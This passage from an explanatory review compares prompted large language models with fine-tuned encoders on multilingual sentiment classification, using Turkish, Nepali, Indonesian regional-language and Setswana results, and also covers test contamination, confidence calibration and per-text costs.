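One review labelled neutral calls the quality middling and advises buyers to order one size up because the garment is narrow. Another annotator might well label it mildly negative. BERTurk had about 1,150 neutral examples from which to learn what these two annotators counted as neutral, while the prompted models had only the word "neutral". Labelled examples in the prompt might have helped, but Karakaş and Şimşek did not try them.

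Two features of the test probably put the prompted models at a disadvantage. The researchers removed numbers, special characters and stopwords (very common words, which often include "but") from the reviews, and apparently gave all the models this stripped text. This may reduce the accuracy of the language models, which were trained on ordinary sentences, more than that of a classifier trained on stripped reviews. All six prompted models were also open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the result doesn't extend to the strongest models of 2026.

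### Stronger models on languages with less text

*The Skipped Beat* (Zhang, Doan and colleagues, 2023) tested prompted ChatGPT on 169 datasets in 64 languages. Of these datasets, 77 were for sentiment and the rest were for related tasks such as detecting irony and hate speech. ChatGPT trailed the best fine-tuned encoder by about 12 points.

The best models of 2025 and 2026 have reversed that result on several sentiment collections. The table compares their macro-F1, in per cent, with that of encoders fine-tuned on each collection's own texts. A negative difference means the prompted model did better.

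| Texts | Labels | Best fine-tuned encoder | Best prompted model | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali tweets | 3 | 87.7 | 89.6 (Claude Opus 5.5) | −1.9 |
| Nepali tweets | 5 | 73.4 | 83.8 (Claude Opus 5.5) | −10.4 |
| Indonesian, English and 10 regional languages of Indonesia | 3 | 80.7 | 89.0 (Claude Opus 5.5) | −8.3 |
| Seven regional languages of Indonesia | 2 | 82.8 | 87.7 (Claude Opus 5.5) | −4.9 |
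| Setswana tweets | 3 | 53.6 | 62.2 (GPT-5, with examples) | −8.6 |

The Nepali figures come from *NEPSEE*, whose test set has 479 sentences. With three sentiment labels, Claude Opus 5.5's lead is within the margin of error. With five, it is significant, mainly because the encoders had only 14 training sentences that were unambiguously "strongly negative" and 43 that were unambiguously "strongly positive". A prompted model needs no examples of either.

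The Nepali test also avoids the difficulty that made the prompted models do badly in Turkish. It excludes 1,704 sentences whose polarity the two annotators disagreed on, most of them borderline neutral cases. Including these sentences might give a larger advantage to a model trained on one annotator's habits.

Some of the loss in Nepali encoders comes from a software setting. NepBERTa is an encoder pre-trained on Nepali news. By default, the program that splits its input text into fragments deletes about 45 per cent of the marks that represent vowels and join consonants in the Nepali script. Restoring the marks raised NepBERTa's macro-F1 from 79.3 to 87.7. The same change lowered another Nepali encoder's score from 81.7 to 72.1, because its developers had evidently pre-trained it on text without the marks.

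Without any labels, a user can find out whether to keep or remove the marks by hiding some words and checking which setting lets the encoder predict them better. NepBERTa predicted 52 per cent of the hidden words correctly with the marks and 21 per cent without them. The other encoder predicted 7 per cent correctly with them and 65 per cent without.

The two Indonesian rows come from *Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026), which used parallel collections in which native speakers had translated the same Indonesian sentences into regional languages. The encoders had 500 labelled sentences per language in the first collection and 3,400 in the second, but scored below Claude Opus 5.5 on both. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 also beat the encoders, but the small Claude Haiku 4.5 did not, scoring 72.9 per cent on the first collection.

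These scores are averages over all the languages in a collection, so they can hide a large loss in one language. Fadli and colleagues report results by language for Jev, a cheap decision model (a model that returns a probability for each of a fixed list of answers instead of writing text). Jev averaged 78 per cent on the first collection, with 87 in Javanese, which has tens of millions of speakers, and 51 in Buginese, a language of Sulawesi.

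When the researchers gave Jev the Indonesian originals of the Buginese sentences, its accuracy rose by 37 points. Machine-translating the Buginese sentences into Indonesian raised its accuracy by only 12 points, and machine translation made Jev less accurate in 6 of the 13 language versions where the researchers tried it.

The Setswana result, from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, depends on examples in the prompt. Without them, GPT-5 scored 56.8 per cent, still above the best encoder. Gemini 3 scored 57 per cent with or without examples.

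Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, compared 25 open decision models on the same questions in English and 13 other languages. The questions covered tasks such as topic, intent and toxicity rather than polarity. Every model was less accurate in each of the other languages than in English. The average loss was 1.8 points in French and 1.7 in German, but 7.3 in Swahili and 7.8 in Tamil.

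The choice of base model (the general model that developers adapt into a decision model) made a large difference in some languages. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. In German and Spanish, the two groups were almost level. A ranking based on English tests is therefore a poor guide to which model to use for Tamil.

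Performance also varied by task. Models recognised the topic of a text about as well in other languages as in English, but in detecting toxicity they lost 6 points on average, and 37 on human-translated Swahili texts. Polarity probably falls between these tasks, because obvious praise is as easy to spot as a topic, while sarcasm and polite criticism require the kind of judgement that detecting toxicity does.

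The models' confidence fell only half as much as their accuracy. Du and colleagues set each model's confidence threshold so that 95 per cent of the answers above it were correct in English. At the same threshold, 90 per cent were correct in Tamil, so the error rate among accepted answers doubled. Users who have people check only the low-confidence labels need to set the threshold separately for each language.

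### Test reviews seen in training

A language model may score well on a public test because its training data contained the test. The reviews that Rajiv and colleagues used come from the Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) lists this corpus among the collections whose development or test texts were found in C4, the Pile, OSCAR and RedPajama v2, four large bodies of web text used for pre-training. The list includes any collection with more than zero per cent overlap, so the amount may be small. The report does not show that Claude, GPT or Gemini were trained on the reviews, and their developers do not publish their training data.

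One Turkish result may reflect heavy contamination. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) tested how well several language models could predict the star ratings of shop reviews, from one to five. BERTurk was right on 66 per cent of the reviews, GPT-4 Turbo on 64 per cent and Gemini 1.0 Pro on all of them. Four-star and five-star reviews often read alike, so nobody could infer every rating from the text. The paper suggests that Gemini had seen reviews from the site during pre-training, though a fault in the test could also produce a perfect score.

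Contamination also hides differences between languages. Suppose a model has memorised a share s of the test texts, always gets those right, and has a true accuracy a on the others. Its measured accuracy is

s + (1 − s) × a.

If a model has memorised the same share s of the reviews in two languages, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − s. For example, if it had memorised a quarter of the reviews, a true gap of 8 points would be measured as 6. The small gap between French and Japanese could therefore be an underestimate, but memorisation alone could hide a large gap only if it covered most of the reviews.

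Translating a test does not prevent data contamination, in which a model has seen the test questions in training. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that four open models all scored higher on the English originals of a well-known knowledge test after being trained on Arabic versions of benchmark questions. Translation is very common in multilingual testing. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 242 datasets and reports that 56 per cent of dataset-language pairs were translations from English.

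Translated tests can also be too easy. Du and colleagues gave their models the same reading questions translated by humans and by a language model. Average accuracy was 98.8 per cent on the English originals, 97.7 on the machine translations and 94.1 on the human ones. The drop from English was therefore about a quarter as large with machine translation as with human translation.

The models in the previous section may have seen the first Indonesian collection in training, because it has been public since 2022, but their ranking was similar on the second, more recent one. The Nepali results are the least likely to be affected by such exposure. The tweets run up to August 2026 and the models labelled them at the beginning of October, which left almost no time for the annotators' labels to reach a training set.

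A user can avoid the whole problem by testing a model on private texts, such as customer emails that never appeared online.

### When a small fine-tuned model still wins

A fine-tuned encoder is the better choice when the labels follow a local rule that a short prompt doesn't convey, such as the boundary of the neutral class in the Turkish reviews or the labeling of bug reports as neutral on developers' sites.

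Users who can't send their texts to an outside company often have to run a small model on their own machines, where fine-tuning helps even with little data. NepBERTa reached 83.3 per cent on three labels after fine-tuning on just 224 Nepali sentences, compared with 79.0 for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 without fine-tuning. In Buginese, Fadli and colleagues matched Jev with a word-count classifier trained on only 25 labelled sentences. In eight of the other nine regional languages, neither that classifier nor a fine-tuned encoder reliably matched Jev, even with 500 labelled sentences.

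Encoders can also do better when there is a lot of labelled text. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted systems with encoders on four emotions in ten collections of social media posts in five languages. On average, the three best prompted systems scored about one point of macro-F1 below an encoder fine-tuned on the same collection. The fine-tuned encoder scored much higher only on the largest collection. Its advantage also depends on having labels from the target collection. Encoders fine-tuned on one of the other collections scored 8 to 15 points below the prompted systems.

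The comparison changes again when the task is more detailed than a single label per text. *Zero-Shot to Full-Resource* (2026) covers aspect-based sentiment analysis in seven European languages. This task finds opinions about particular features, such as a restaurant's food or service. Large language models fine-tuned on labelled examples scored highest. Prompted models came close only in the simpler versions of the task, where small encoders were also competitive.

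Where the large model is more accurate, the choice often depends on cost. Fadli and colleagues report $9 to $11 per 1,000 texts for Claude Opus 5.5 and less than two cents for Jev. The Opus figure probably includes some overhead from the command-line program they used. At those prices, a million reviews would cost about $10,000 with Opus and less than $20 with Jev, while an encoder on the user's own computer has no fee per text.

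The researchers also combined two cheap models. Jev labelled every text, and a fine-tuned Indonesian encoder then relabelled those where Jev's confidence was lowest. For emotions, rerouting 30 per cent of the texts gave a macro-F1 of 67.6 per cent, compared with 62.9 for Jev alone and 64.7 for the encoder alone. On three-label sentiment, the combination beat the better single model by less than a point, which could be due to chance.
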